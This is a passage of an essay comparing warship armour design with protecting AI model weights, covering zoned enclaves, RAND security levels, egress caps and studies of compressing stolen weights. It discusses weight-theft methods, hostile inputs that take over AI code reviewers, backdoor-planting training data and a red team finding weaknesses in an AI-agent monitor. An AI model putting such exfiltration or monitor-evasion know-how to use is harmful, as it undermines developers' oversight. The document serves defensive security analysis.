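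NavWeaps' *South Dakota Damage Analysis*, by Robert Lundgren and Nathan Okun, re-examines the hits using photographs, ship's plans and Japanese records. It identifies many of the shells differently from the Bureau and counts 26 or 27 hits, depending on whether a shell or only fragments struck one radar platform. The totals below count the platform strike as a shell hit.

| What the shell did | Hits |
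|---|---|
| Exploded fully | 12 |
| Exploded weakly against the main belt | 2 |
| Met nothing solid enough to start its fuse | 4 |
| Left the ship before its long delay ran out | 2 |
| Failed because the fuse was probably defective | 3 |
| Broke up, being an anti-aircraft incendiary shell | 2 |
| Was only the broken-off nose of a shell | 1 |
| Failed for reasons that remain unclear | 1 |

On this count, only four shells behaved as the fuse argument predicts, or six including those with the long delay, while twice as many exploded fully.

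The citadel was also tested less severely than the number of hits suggests. Lundgren and Okun credit the Japanese battleship *Kirishima* with six hits from its 14-inch guns, but identify only one as an intact armour-piercing shell. *Kirishima* had come to bombard an airfield and had incendiary shells loaded. Two 8-inch shells hit the belt itself, but they were unlikely to pierce its 12.2 inches of armour.

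These ships differed in much more than their armour. *South Dakota* was nearly new, while *Hiei* dated from before the First World War. *Hood* and *Bismarck* faced the main guns of battleships, and *Hiei* faced American shells with short fuse delays. A fair test would involve firing the same shells from the same range at two ships that differed only in their protection, and no battle came close to those conditions. The *Baden* trials give good evidence that medium armour doesn't keep out heavy shells. The claim that a ship is better off without medium armour is plausible but largely untested.

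### What an AI company has to ration

Weight limits how much armour a warship can carry, while an AI company's security is limited by how much research speed, money and staff attention the company can spare.

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers make 1,000 small code changes a day and a second engineer needs half an hour to check each one. Checking them all would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 people working full time. If only 50 of those changes have to run next to the protected weights, the same checkers could spend ten hours on each. Or the company could keep the half-hour check, assign three or four people to it, and return the others to research. Extra checking adds protection less predictably than extra steel does, since the tenth hour will find fewer faults than the first, but the reason for reducing the protected area is the same.

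The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues reduces the area by dividing a company into zones. From the outside inwards, they are:

1. Black Zones are areas with no network path to anything protected. They can be in the same building as the protected areas.
2. Fences, building entry checks and controlled corridors surround the protected rooms. Their main purpose is to increase the chance that someone notices an intruder early.
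3. Red Zones are hardened rooms with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Only staff with the highest level of vetting may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.
4. The air-gapped SL5 network runs entirely inside Red Zones. Each link between its sites must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers.
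5. Weight Enclaves are isolated parts of that network. Each one occupies a single building, and no network cable may join one enclave directly to another.

Outside data is held in a separate staging area while automated tools scan it for hostile content, such as training examples that would plant a backdoor. People then review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing method reliably detects such content when a skilled attacker has prepared it.

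Only tested and signed code may run in the enclave, but the rule is looser in the network around it. Staff there can try out code that humans have not fully reviewed, and programs that AI models write for their own experiments run on confined machines with few privileges.

In an automated experiment, a powerful model inside the enclave might draft a plan for a better training method. The plan is a few pages of text, so it fits easily within the cap on outgoing data. Less capable models in the wider network turn the plan into code and run the experiment there on smaller models. If the method works, engineers test and sign the new training code before it enters the enclave. The company doesn't have to run these slow checks on the changes that failed, of which there may be hundreds.

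The arrangement still has drawbacks. A researcher who wants to examine the protected model's inner workings has to submit finished code and wait. A company that trains one model across several sites might be unable to keep doing so, because large amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question and ask for ideas.

The area outside the enclaves is also protected. It has no outside connections, it sits in hardened rooms, and the draft assumes that a company already has most of the controls found in existing high-security standards. The rules for staff are also graded, with five levels of sensitivity whose requirements range from basic background checks to interviews and intensive monitoring. The scheme resembles *Dreadnought*'s graded armour as much as *Nevada*'s, with a very thick box in the middle.

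### Weak layers without a fuse

The fuse argument doesn't count against these outer layers, because a weak firewall generally doesn't make an attack more harmful than having no firewall. An intruder who gets past a poor outer defence has lost some time and perhaps left traces, and is no more dangerous than before.

Outer layers can also give warning in time to act, which medium armour couldn't. A shell crosses a ship too quickly for the crew to respond to an alarm, but a state's attempt to reach protected weights may take months. The draft borrows the American government's term "Security in Depth" for layers that improve the chance of catching someone before they reach a Red Zone. It also borrows response times for the alarms on those rooms, which give guards 5 minutes where sensitive material lies in the open and 15 where staff have locked it in approved containers.

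Several weak alarms can add up to a fairly good one. If each of three layers has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing an intruder, the chance that all three miss him is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so the company notices about two intruders in three. But the chances may not be independent. An attacker with an administrator's password may pass every layer that trusts it, and three layers are then no better than one. Thiergart and colleagues want encryption devices from different suppliers for the same reason, since a flaw in one make probably won't appear in the other.

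A few outer layers do behave somewhat like a burster. The draft warns of inputs designed to take over AI systems that review code. If a company puts such a system at its outer boundary and gives it wide privileges, the system can read and act on a hostile file that would otherwise have sat unread on a disk. The remedy is to let the system raise an alarm but never approve anything or hold a key.

Navies also learned that a layer that sets off a weapon can be useful in the right place. No practical deck could stop the heaviest bombs, and a heavy bomb that got through into the citadel was bound to hit something vital. According to NavWeaps, some later battleships therefore had thin armour on the top deck to start a bomb's fuse early, so the bomb would burst before it reached the main armoured deck. An outer computer network full of alarms does a similar job if an intruder has to spend time there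 before getting near the weights.

### The Maginot objection

Ross (2017) argues in *André Maginot's Line* against protecting only critical resources. The column was written for ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors and security staff. France built the Maginot Line to make an invasion through Alsace and Lorraine impractical. Ross says it worked, and Germany invaded through Belgium instead. In his view, a company that concentrates on its critical data and neglects its "Tier 2" systems exposes everything through the easiest route. He adds that attackers adapt, writing other kinds of malicious software when filters began to catch their viruses, then turning to stolen passwords when companies got better at stopping those.

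The objection rests on a real difference between ships and networks. *Nevada*'s designers could rely on long-range shells to hit at scattered points, where many would do little harm. An intruder chooses where to attack and will always look for the weakest way in.

But the Maginot Line failed because it had an open end. Ross recounts that French generals knew it might not work unless it reached the sea, and that politics and money kept it from going further. A ship's belt that stopped at the last magazine would have the same fault if the ends of the box were left open, so designers closed them with armoured bulkheads across the hull. An attacker who controls every office laptop in a company still can't send a command to an enclave with no network path from those laptops.

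Ross also gives part of the reply when he discusses budgets. He quotes Maginot as saying that a Great Wall of France would cost far too much, and asks whether any organisation today is willing to build the equivalent in computing. If none is, a company that refuses to rank its systems will spread its protection thinly, as with the 9.4-inch belt.

His warning still applies to whatever the company leaves outside the enclave, such as research methods, which a thief may take if the weights are too hard to steal. It also applies to anything or anyone that regularly enters the enclave. Engineers write the enclave's code on machines elsewhere, suppliers deliver its chips, and custodians go home at night. An attacker who can corrupt any of these can get around the enclave's defences, so the company has to defend each of them about as well as the enclave itself.

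## Rating the protection against a named attacker

An engineer can't say how thick a belt must be, or how strict an enclave's rules must be, without knowing who will attack it. In 1929, according to Naval Gazing, the US Navy found a compact way to state how well a ship's armour would work against a particular gun. It used the immune zone, the range of distances at which that gun can pierce neither the belt nor the deck of the citadel. RAND's security levels similarly rate the protection of AI weights against particular attackers, but on much weaker evidence.

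### Why armour has a best distance

A shell fired from close by travels fast and nearly flat. It hits the belt almost squarely and can do little more than graze the deck. Gunners have to aim higher to hit a distant target, and the air slows the shell, so it comes down steeply. It hits the belt more slowly and at a slant, but hits the deck more squarely. The belt therefore sets the minimum safe range and the deck sets the maximum.

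A thicker belt lets the ship fight closer to the enemy, and a thicker deck lets it fight further away, but neither makes up for a weakness in the other. If a gun can pierce the belt at ranges under 25,000 yards and the deck at ranges over 22,000, the ship has no safe distance from that gun. NavWeaps adds that a ship can have two immune zones against the same gun if its engines have thinner armour than its magazines.

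Designers used the zone to compare ship designs. In studies for the *North Carolina* class, a 12.25-inch belt and a 4.5-inch deck gave a zone 2,900 yards wide, from 24,100 to 27,000 yards, against an American 14-inch gun. A 14-inch belt and a 5.25-inch deck gave a zone from 20,700 to 30,000 yards, more than three times as wide. The second design carried about 830 tons (7 per cent) more protection, but the two designs also differed in other ways, so the weights are only roughly comparable.

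### *Iowa* against two shells

Naval Gazing's *Armor Part 4* (2017) gives four zones for *Iowa*, an American Second World War battleship with a sloping 12.1-inch belt and a main armoured deck about 6 inches thick. The zones cover two American 16-inch guns, one with a longer barrel, each firing an older shell and a heavier one.

| Gun | Shell | Immune zone (yards) | Width (yards) |
|---|---|---|---|
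| Shorter 16-inch | 2,240 lb | 17,600 to 31,200 | 13,600 |
| Shorter 16-inch | 2,700 lb | 20,400 to 26,700 | 6,300 |
| Longer 16-inch (*Iowa*'s own) | 2,240 lb | 21,700 to 32,100 | 10,400 |
| Longer 16-inch (*Iowa*'s own) | 2,700 lb | 23,600 to 27,400 | 3,800 |

With the shorter gun, a shell one fifth heavier cut the zone by more than half, although the armour was the same. A ship 19,000 yards from the enemy would have been safe from the older shell but not from the newer one.

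The longer gun could pierce the belt from further away, but its shells came down at a shallower angle and were slightly less effective against the deck, so guns can't be ranked simply from weak to strong.

NavWeaps lists several mistakes in how people used the idea. Some took "immune" to mean invulnerable, though a shell that fails to pierce the armour can still buckle plates and wreck things nearby. Others forgot that the calculation used a different gun from the enemy's. Nobody settled how a captain would reach the right distance and stay there. At night or in bad weather, ships often met at ranges where no practical armour would have helped. *South Dakota*, whose armour was much like *Iowa*'s, came under fire off Guadalcanal at about 5,800 yards. The zones in the table are for American guns, not Japanese ones, but the nearest starts three times as far away.

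### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

To build its scale in 2024, RAND first sorted attackers by resources and skill into five classes of operational capacity, from OC1, the weakest, to OC5. It then listed 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine groups, including running unauthorised code, corrupting a supplier, bribing an employee and breaking into the building. RAND included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are still secret.

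The researchers next asked the experts to rate how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score describes the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. After several rounds of feedback and some workshops, the researchers settled on a "center of mass" of opinion, and they overruled experts only where known cases contradicted the experts' views.

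If an attack method scores above 1 for a class of attacker, the defence against it is added at the matching security level. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company can ignore those eight if it worries only about criminals and angry employees, but not if it worries about states.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
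| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, regular updates, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of security |
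| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Critical protections in hardware, weights shielded while in use; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, formal verification of key hardware; eight layers |

SL3 is the first level designed for an attacker who already has some unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company. To reach it, the company gives fewer people access to the weights, sets up decoys, and has an elite outside team try to break in with full knowledge of the design. At SL5, the company puts security so far ahead of convenience that it leaves a critical system broken rather than plug in an outside device to fix it. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

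The definitions are also worded more cautiously at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. The number of layers doubles at each step from SL3, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement.

### A thousand experts and a billion dollars

RAND describes the OC5 attacker as an operation roughly comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years on one target with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades, intercept communications, and rely on legal cover. For comparison, RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on all its cyber operations combined.

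Even the most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations, though they can mount more than a hundred ordinary (OC4) operations a year. An AI company deciding between SL4 and SL5 therefore has to guess whether some government would use one of its few OC5 operations to target the company's weights.

Like an immune zone, a rating on the scale means little until someone names the attacker. In both, strong protection against one route of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. RAND warns that more work against unauthorised code won't compensate for poor locks, just as a thicker belt doesn't make up for a thin deck.

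RAND assumes that each class of attacker can do everything the weaker classes can, but real attackers, like naval guns, don't rank so neatly. Its OC3 class groups criminal gangs with disgruntled employees because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. A captain in trouble could try to move farther from the enemy, but a company has no equivalent of range, because a model that serves customers over the internet is always within reach of every attacker.

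### Firing trials and expert opinion

The Royal Navy could fire its new shells into *Baden* and go aboard to look at the holes. The immune zone is still a theoretical figure, but navies could test the armour on which it was based by firing at that armour.

Even a real test can mislead designers. American inspectors cared mainly about whether a shell got through a plate intact and fit to explode, according to *Armor Part 4*. As American shells got stronger, makers thickened the hardened face of their plates, which made the plates better at breaking shells but worse at keeping them out. British and German makers improved their armour by about 25 per cent over that of the early 1920s, but American makers didn't. RAND sees a similar danger in prescriptive security frameworks, which can lead a company to focus on the listed requirements instead of its own needs.

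RAND had no equivalent of the *Baden*, the German battleship that the Royal Navy fired on in tests in 1921, so it relied on experts' judgement. The experts mostly agreed about what the three weaker classes of attacker could do but disagreed about the two stronger ones, which are the ones that matter for a citadel. They differed most over attacks through leaked signals, such as a machine's radio emissions, and over whether attackers have large stocks of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Past cases can't settle these disagreements either. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so anyone who judges the threat by known thefts will underestimate it.

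The closest equivalent to a firing trial is a red team, a group the company hires to attack it. A red team of ten skilled people working for three months puts in 2.5 person-years. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people over three years puts in 3,000, or 1,200 times as much. The red team also has to obey the law, so it can't blackmail an engineer, tamper with chips at a foreign factory or tap a national telephone network. RAND asks for better testers at the higher levels, including people who have dealt with intelligence agencies. This helps, but no commercial team can fully imitate a top state.

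A red team that gets in has proved that the defences can be breached, often with little effort. In early 2026, one person from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If a red team fails, the company learns only that it can resist that particular team.

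### The companies' ratings in December 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The industry recommendations include security roughly at SL4 for models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. For the first kind of model, Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as its existing standard, ASL-3. For the second, it promises ambitious research projects on security.

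Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if only careful developers pause to build defences, the least careful ones will set the pace. However, if it clearly leads the field with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained. The argument about pace is fair as far as competition goes, but a thief gains just as much from badly guarded weights whether or not the company's rivals guard theirs.

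The policy also explicitly ties the level of security to the attacker. A company should defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible international safety regime but need not treat actors inside one as threats to its weights, so a treaty could change how much protection the company needs.

Anthropic has also narrowed the range of attackers ASL-3 covers without changing the protections themselves. ASL-3 once excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025, the company reworded a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state has compromised (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a company can meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

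In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put state attackers who chain new zero-days outside the scope of its protections and said that no frontier developer could stop them. The report lists ten security measures, such as requiring two people to approve access to weights, but rud.is points out that the company blacked out its caveats on six of them without identifying which. There are good reasons to hide weaknesses from attackers, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the rating.

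The same report describes a smaller failure. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained an access key through a flaw in a data-collection platform and used an unreleased model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of discovering it. The contractors never reached the weights, but they got past the controls on who could use the model without a state's resources.

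On 4 December the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, saying that neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, but it matters less for the main conclusion because Anthropic conceded in its own August report that it can't reliably stop such attackers.

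Neither account rates Google DeepMind. Anthropic's remark about frontier developers would cover it, but Anthropic presumably knows little about a competitor's defences.

Anthropic (2026) added goals in October for the physical security of its data centres and the security of the machines it runs directly. The SL5 Task Force, the group that Thiergart described, aims to give companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, though even if it succeeds, companies would still have to choose to adopt it.

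### Heavier shells from AI

RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and its researchers warned that some scores might change substantially. AI systems that find and exploit software flaws have since begun to change what attackers can do.

When Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April, Fortune (2026) reported that even attackers without much technical skill could now launch automated attacks on thousands of systems at once. Anthropic (2026), in a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, found that AI helped attackers at every stage of an intrusion, and considered this a bigger danger than the mass production of exploits. CyberScoop picked out some cases from that report:

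- One automated workflow examined the built-in software of network equipment and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.
- One attack went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
- In a third case, AI agents did nearly all the work of a breach that ended, about 34 hours later, in the release of more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 organisations.

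These cases matter for the rating because RAND distinguishes stronger attackers from weaker ones partly by how many zero-days they have. At SL3, RAND assumes that an attacker may have a few, and at SL4 it asks for four layers because states may have many. A criminal group that finds a dozen a month begins to resemble OC4 in that respect. A company's SL3 defences then protect it less well than before, even though they haven't changed, just as *Iowa*'s armour protected the ship less well against the 2,700-pound shell.

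A gang with AI resembles a state only in part. The dozen findings were possible flaws, and some may have been useless. AI doesn't give a gang spies inside a chip factory or decades of access to telephone networks. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, which is the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. A company can sometimes patch a program in an afternoon, far faster than a navy could re-armour *Iowa*.

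Encryption is harder to repair once someone has copied the encrypted file. Faisal reports that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. If those discoveries break the encryption a company has been using for its weights, it can switch to a stronger kind, but anyone who copied the encrypted file earlier may still be able to open it.

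### Can anyone protect a file in daily use?

RAND's experts disagreed about this from the start. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

In an online debate about companies that automate their research, one advocate of SL5 proposed that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights should have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. This is a better target than "plausibly" because it specifies a probability and a period. Even so, an 80 per cent chance of surviving two years means roughly a one in ten chance of theft each year. If three states independently made such efforts, each with an 80 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three failed would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

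A sceptic who had worked in formal security replied that no set of measures could give even 80 per cent for a file in use. Trying to reach that level would require isolation and supply-chain rules so strict that they would more or less shut the company down. In the sceptic's experience, organisations that heard what real protection required refused, adopted something much weaker and called it equivalent. The sceptic preferred to prepare for what happens after a theft.

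RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for data centres that run finished models behind one-way links and formally verified protocols, and concludes that stakeholders could build them today with proven technology. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on who can go near the machines. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

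The answer probably depends on what "daily use" means. A few hundred officials could put questions to a model in such a building. The sceptic had in mind something much closer to a company whose researchers change its code every day and whose customers expect an answer in seconds. Rosen similarly argues that isolating systems and restricting staff would slow the development of models.

IFP, an American think tank, wants the government to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and to build a prototype in a government facility. The prototype would be more useful if American intelligence agencies then tried to steal the weights from it. They have some of the skills and secret tools that RAND attributes to OC5, and they could attack a government building with permission. This would test the prototype against only one state's methods, but it would be closer to the *Baden* trials than anything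 a commercial red team can offer.

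## Limiting what can leave the core

A battleship's citadel needed openings so that the crew could load the guns and run the boilers, and a secure enclave needs them so that the model inside can answer questions. Anything that passes through an opening bypasses the wall, so ship designers protected the openings separately. An AI company can limit the rate at which data leaves the enclave so that copying out the model's weights would take months or years.

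### Protecting the hoists and funnels

In a British warship of the First World War, a propellant charge passed from the magazine through a handling room, up a trunk inside the barbette to a working chamber, and on to the guns. The barbette's armour kept shells out of this route, but a fire that started in the turret could still travel down it, so designers added barriers inside. According to Naval Gazing (2018), crews normally kept each charge sealed in its case until just before it went to the gun. Safety doors along the route were meant to stop flash, the burst of flame from burning propellant.

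Funnels were a simpler problem because only smoke had to get out. Besides armouring the sides of the exhaust ducts, designers could fit an armoured grating where the ducts passed through the armoured deck, with holes that let gas out but stopped large shell fragments.

### The explosions at Jutland

The British and German fleets fought off Jutland, Denmark, on 31 May 1916. Brooks (2016), in *The Battle of Jutland*, puts casualties at 6,768 British and 3,058 German killed and wounded. Three British battlecruisers (fast ships with heavy guns and fairly thin armour) blew up: *Indefatigable*, *Queen Mary* and *Invincible*. More than half of the British dead were from their crews.

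The National Archives' *Private Navy Report on the Loss of the Indefatigable 1916 (ADM 1/8477/308)* reproduces an early explanation from inside the navy. Its writer noted that all three ships sank before they had been hit heavily, and concluded that flame had reached the magazines. Crews had moved charges of cordite, the British propellant, without fireproof cases. They usually kept some in the handling room, the trunk, the working chamber and the turret, so the charges formed "a direct train of Cordite from the turret to the magazine".

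The crews wanted to fire faster. Naval Gazing adds that the British had little confidence in their aim at long range and so expected to need more ammunition. The crews packed extra cordite into spaces meant as flash barriers, opened many cases early, and removed most of the safety doors.

*Lion*, the battlecruisers' flagship, had much the same armour as *Queen Mary* and survived. A German shell burst inside one of its turrets and started a fire that smouldered for nearly half an hour, then set off eight charges in the working chamber. The pressure buckled the magazine doors, but the crew had already shut them and flooded the magazine. The publisher's summary of Grant (2024), *The Autobiography of Chief Gunner Alexander Grant*, gives much of the credit to Grant, who had insisted on proper precautions in *Lion* before the battle. Nobody had imposed them on the other ships. According to a post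 on Great War Forum, fleet orders of 1918 said that shutting the door had probably done more to save the ship than the flooding.

Thin armour may also have played a part. NavWeaps calls the deck protection of the time tragically inadequate against steeply falling shells, and the navy later added an inch of steel above *Lion*'s magazines and on its turret roofs. The inquiry after the battle reached no agreement. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises a 1998 article by Nicholas Lambert that blames the stacking of cordite in the turrets. Both explanations could be true, since a shell had to get into a turret to start the fire. But *Lion*'s survival shows that a ship could lose a turret without sinking. At Dogger Bank in 1915, *Lion* had set fire to propellant in the German *Seydlitz*, and the fire burnt out two turrets and killed 159 men without destroying the ship.

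### A slow line out

Flash was dangerous because it travelled into the magazine, but the danger with weights is that they get out, so the AI counterpart of the safety door acts on outgoing data. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Rather like the funnel grating, it lets small things through and holds back very large ones without identifying them.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap on all network traffic leaving a Weight Enclave. If the only outgoing line physically can't carry more than 20 kilobytes a second, an intruder who controls every computer in the enclave still can't send data out faster than that, even if nobody notices the theft. Engineers can test the cap by trying to exceed it and timing the transfer. The federal security controls that the draft standard builds on already call for regular tests of this kind.

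Suppose the weights take up *S* bytes, and a thief can shrink them by a factor of *k* before sending them. The thief then has to send *S*/*k* bytes. If the cap is *r* bytes a second, the theft takes

*T* = *S* / (*k* × *r*) seconds.

At 1 megabyte a second, the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model would need two million seconds to leave, or about 23 days.

| Cap | Time to remove 2 TB | Time if compressed tenfold |
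|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 20 kB/s | 3.2 years | 116 days |

A company can also use the formula to choose its cap. If a thief can compress this model tenfold, the cap has to be about 6,300 bytes a second for the theft to take a year. If the thief can compress it a hundredfold, the cap has to be about 630 bytes a second, which is enough text for about 60 people reading at once.

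Whether such a cap is workable depends on how much data the company legitimately needs to send. Software can represent a token in about two bytes, so a public service that produces a million tokens a second needs a line that carries 2 megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief could send out the whole model in under 12 days, or in little more than a day if he compressed it tenfold. Using the entire line would cut off customers and expose the theft, but with the same compression he could use a tenth of the line and still finish within 12 days.

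A cap of 20 kilobytes a second carries 10,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 2,000 people reading continuously. That would be enough for a company's own researchers, though perhaps not if they also had thousands of AI agents outside the enclave requesting long answers. A public service has a worse problem as it grows, because each new customer adds to the outgoing traffic while the weights stay the same size. A company with several enclaves also has to add their caps together, since an intruder in ten of them could take a different tenth of the weights from each.

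### How small a thief can make the weights

The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of *k*. Companies already compress models up to about fourfold to make them cheaper to run. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief can compress a model further, because he doesn't need the compressed copy to run. He can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training.

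They tried this on two small public models from the Qwen2 family and measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores about 25 per cent. In the table, compression is relative to the usual 16 bits per weight.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
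| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| 7 billion weights | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight, which Brown and colleagues round up to 16-fold compression. The repair took a billion tokens of training text, about 0.01 per cent of the amount used in the original training. A model that started from random weights and received the same training scored no better than guessing, so the repaired model's performance depended on the stolen weights.

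The larger model degraded much more, but it had only a twentieth as much repair training, so the result doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect they are easier, and suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold. That figure rests only on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals. They didn't test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. So 160 isn't a measured value of *k*, but a careful company would still consider it. At 20 kilobytes a second, it would cut the time to steal the 2-terabyte model from 116 days to about a week.

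Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft through a public service would take. Their formula is essentially the one above, with *r* as the part of the customers' traffic that a thief could secretly use. Under their most dangerous assumptions, stealing a model with 1.8 trillion weights through a text-only service would take about 6,000 days, or about 190 days if the weights were compressed 32-fold. If the average user also received one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and less than four with it, because images contain far more data than text. They therefore suggest keeping the language model's servers physically apart from the machines that assemble the final output, so that only text has to leave the core.

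A cap delays a thief, but the company still has to catch him. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. At that rate, a thief who needs 116 days has an 89 per cent chance of success. If the company can raise the daily chance of detection to 1 per cent, his chance of success falls to 31 per cent.

They tested three further defences, with mixed results:

- Extra training can make the weights harder to compress, but only by 3 to 10 per cent, so it lengthens a theft very little.
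- Constantly rearranging the weights, without changing what the model does, is meant to stop a thief from fitting together pieces taken at different times. An attacker can undo much of the rearrangement, though recovering a whole model this way proved much harder than recovering one layer.
- A hidden watermark in the weights can record where and when a copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip, and it survived further training.

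The watermark adds little overhead, so it is worth having, but it helps only after a theft. Brown and colleagues didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

### Shrinking the legitimate traffic

A company can tighten its cap on outgoing data without turning away customers if it compresses the answers it sends them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measures how far those answers can be compressed.

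Their most cautious method preserves every word. Identical copies of a small language model sit on both sides of the boundary and predict each next token, so a token rated as likely takes very few bits to send. With a general-purpose small model, real chatbot conversations shrank to 18 per cent of their original size. Versions trained on particular topics brought this down to 9 per cent, or 10 per cent when software had to pick the topic from the user's question.

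If the exact wording doesn't matter, the large model can rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. This reduced answers to competition mathematics problems to about 3 per cent of their original size, with little effect on accuracy.

Applied to the service that produces a million tokens a second, these ratios would have the following effect on the theft of a 2-terabyte model:

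| Form of the answers | Line the service needs | Time to steal the model | Time if compressed tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2 MB/s | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| Compressed, every word kept | 180 kB/s | 129 days | 13 days |
| Rewritten briefly, then compressed | 60 kB/s | 386 days | 39 days |

Losslessly compressing the answers roughly offsets a tenfold compression of the weights. A public service is still much less protected than internal use at 20 kilobytes a second.

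The compressor is a trained model, but the company doesn't have to trust it to keep the weights in. If it fails, the hardware still enforces the cap, though customers get slow or garbled answers. Such failures are likely, because both copies must make identical predictions and chips don't always produce the same numbers.

The third method is based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the core, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the experiment, drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. A large model inside, Claude Opus 4.5, replies, and the small model revises its draft. The large model's side can work out what the small model will ask, so only ten bits have to leave the core. Rinberg and colleagues found that, of the problems Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, Haiku solved 23 to 72 per cent on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones after the ten replies. The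 72 per cent figure comes from only 12 problems.

In a control, Haiku answered its own questions. On school mathematics problems it fixed 19 per cent of its mistakes, compared with 23 per cent when Opus answered. On programming problems the figures were 36 and 38 per cent, and on competition mathematics Haiku did better alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from Haiku checking its own work, which requires no data from the core. Opus could also see the correct answers when it replied, which would not be possible in a real service. Results on the programming problems were better when Opus also wrote the questions, but then the questions would have to cross the boundary too.

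Rinberg and colleagues propose that the strongest model send only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model, which writes the full replies. Customers would currently lose too much of the stronger model's ability, but the arrangement might suit a model too dangerous to connect in any other way.

### Sending less in the first place

Thiergart and colleagues save bandwidth mainly by sending out only what needs to leave. One measure is to remove thinking tokens, the notes a model writes before its answer. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of notes and a 1,000-token answer, sending only the answer cuts the traffic by 90%. The tools for studying the model's inner workings, which already sit inside the enclave, can send out just their findings. For a test with 10,000 questions, the enclave can send out one score instead of 10,000 answers.

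The approach assumes that the weights are far larger than the output, and Thiergart and colleagues say a company needs other controls when they aren't. A 50-gigabyte model could be sent out over a 20-kilobyte-per-second line in 29 days, even without compression.

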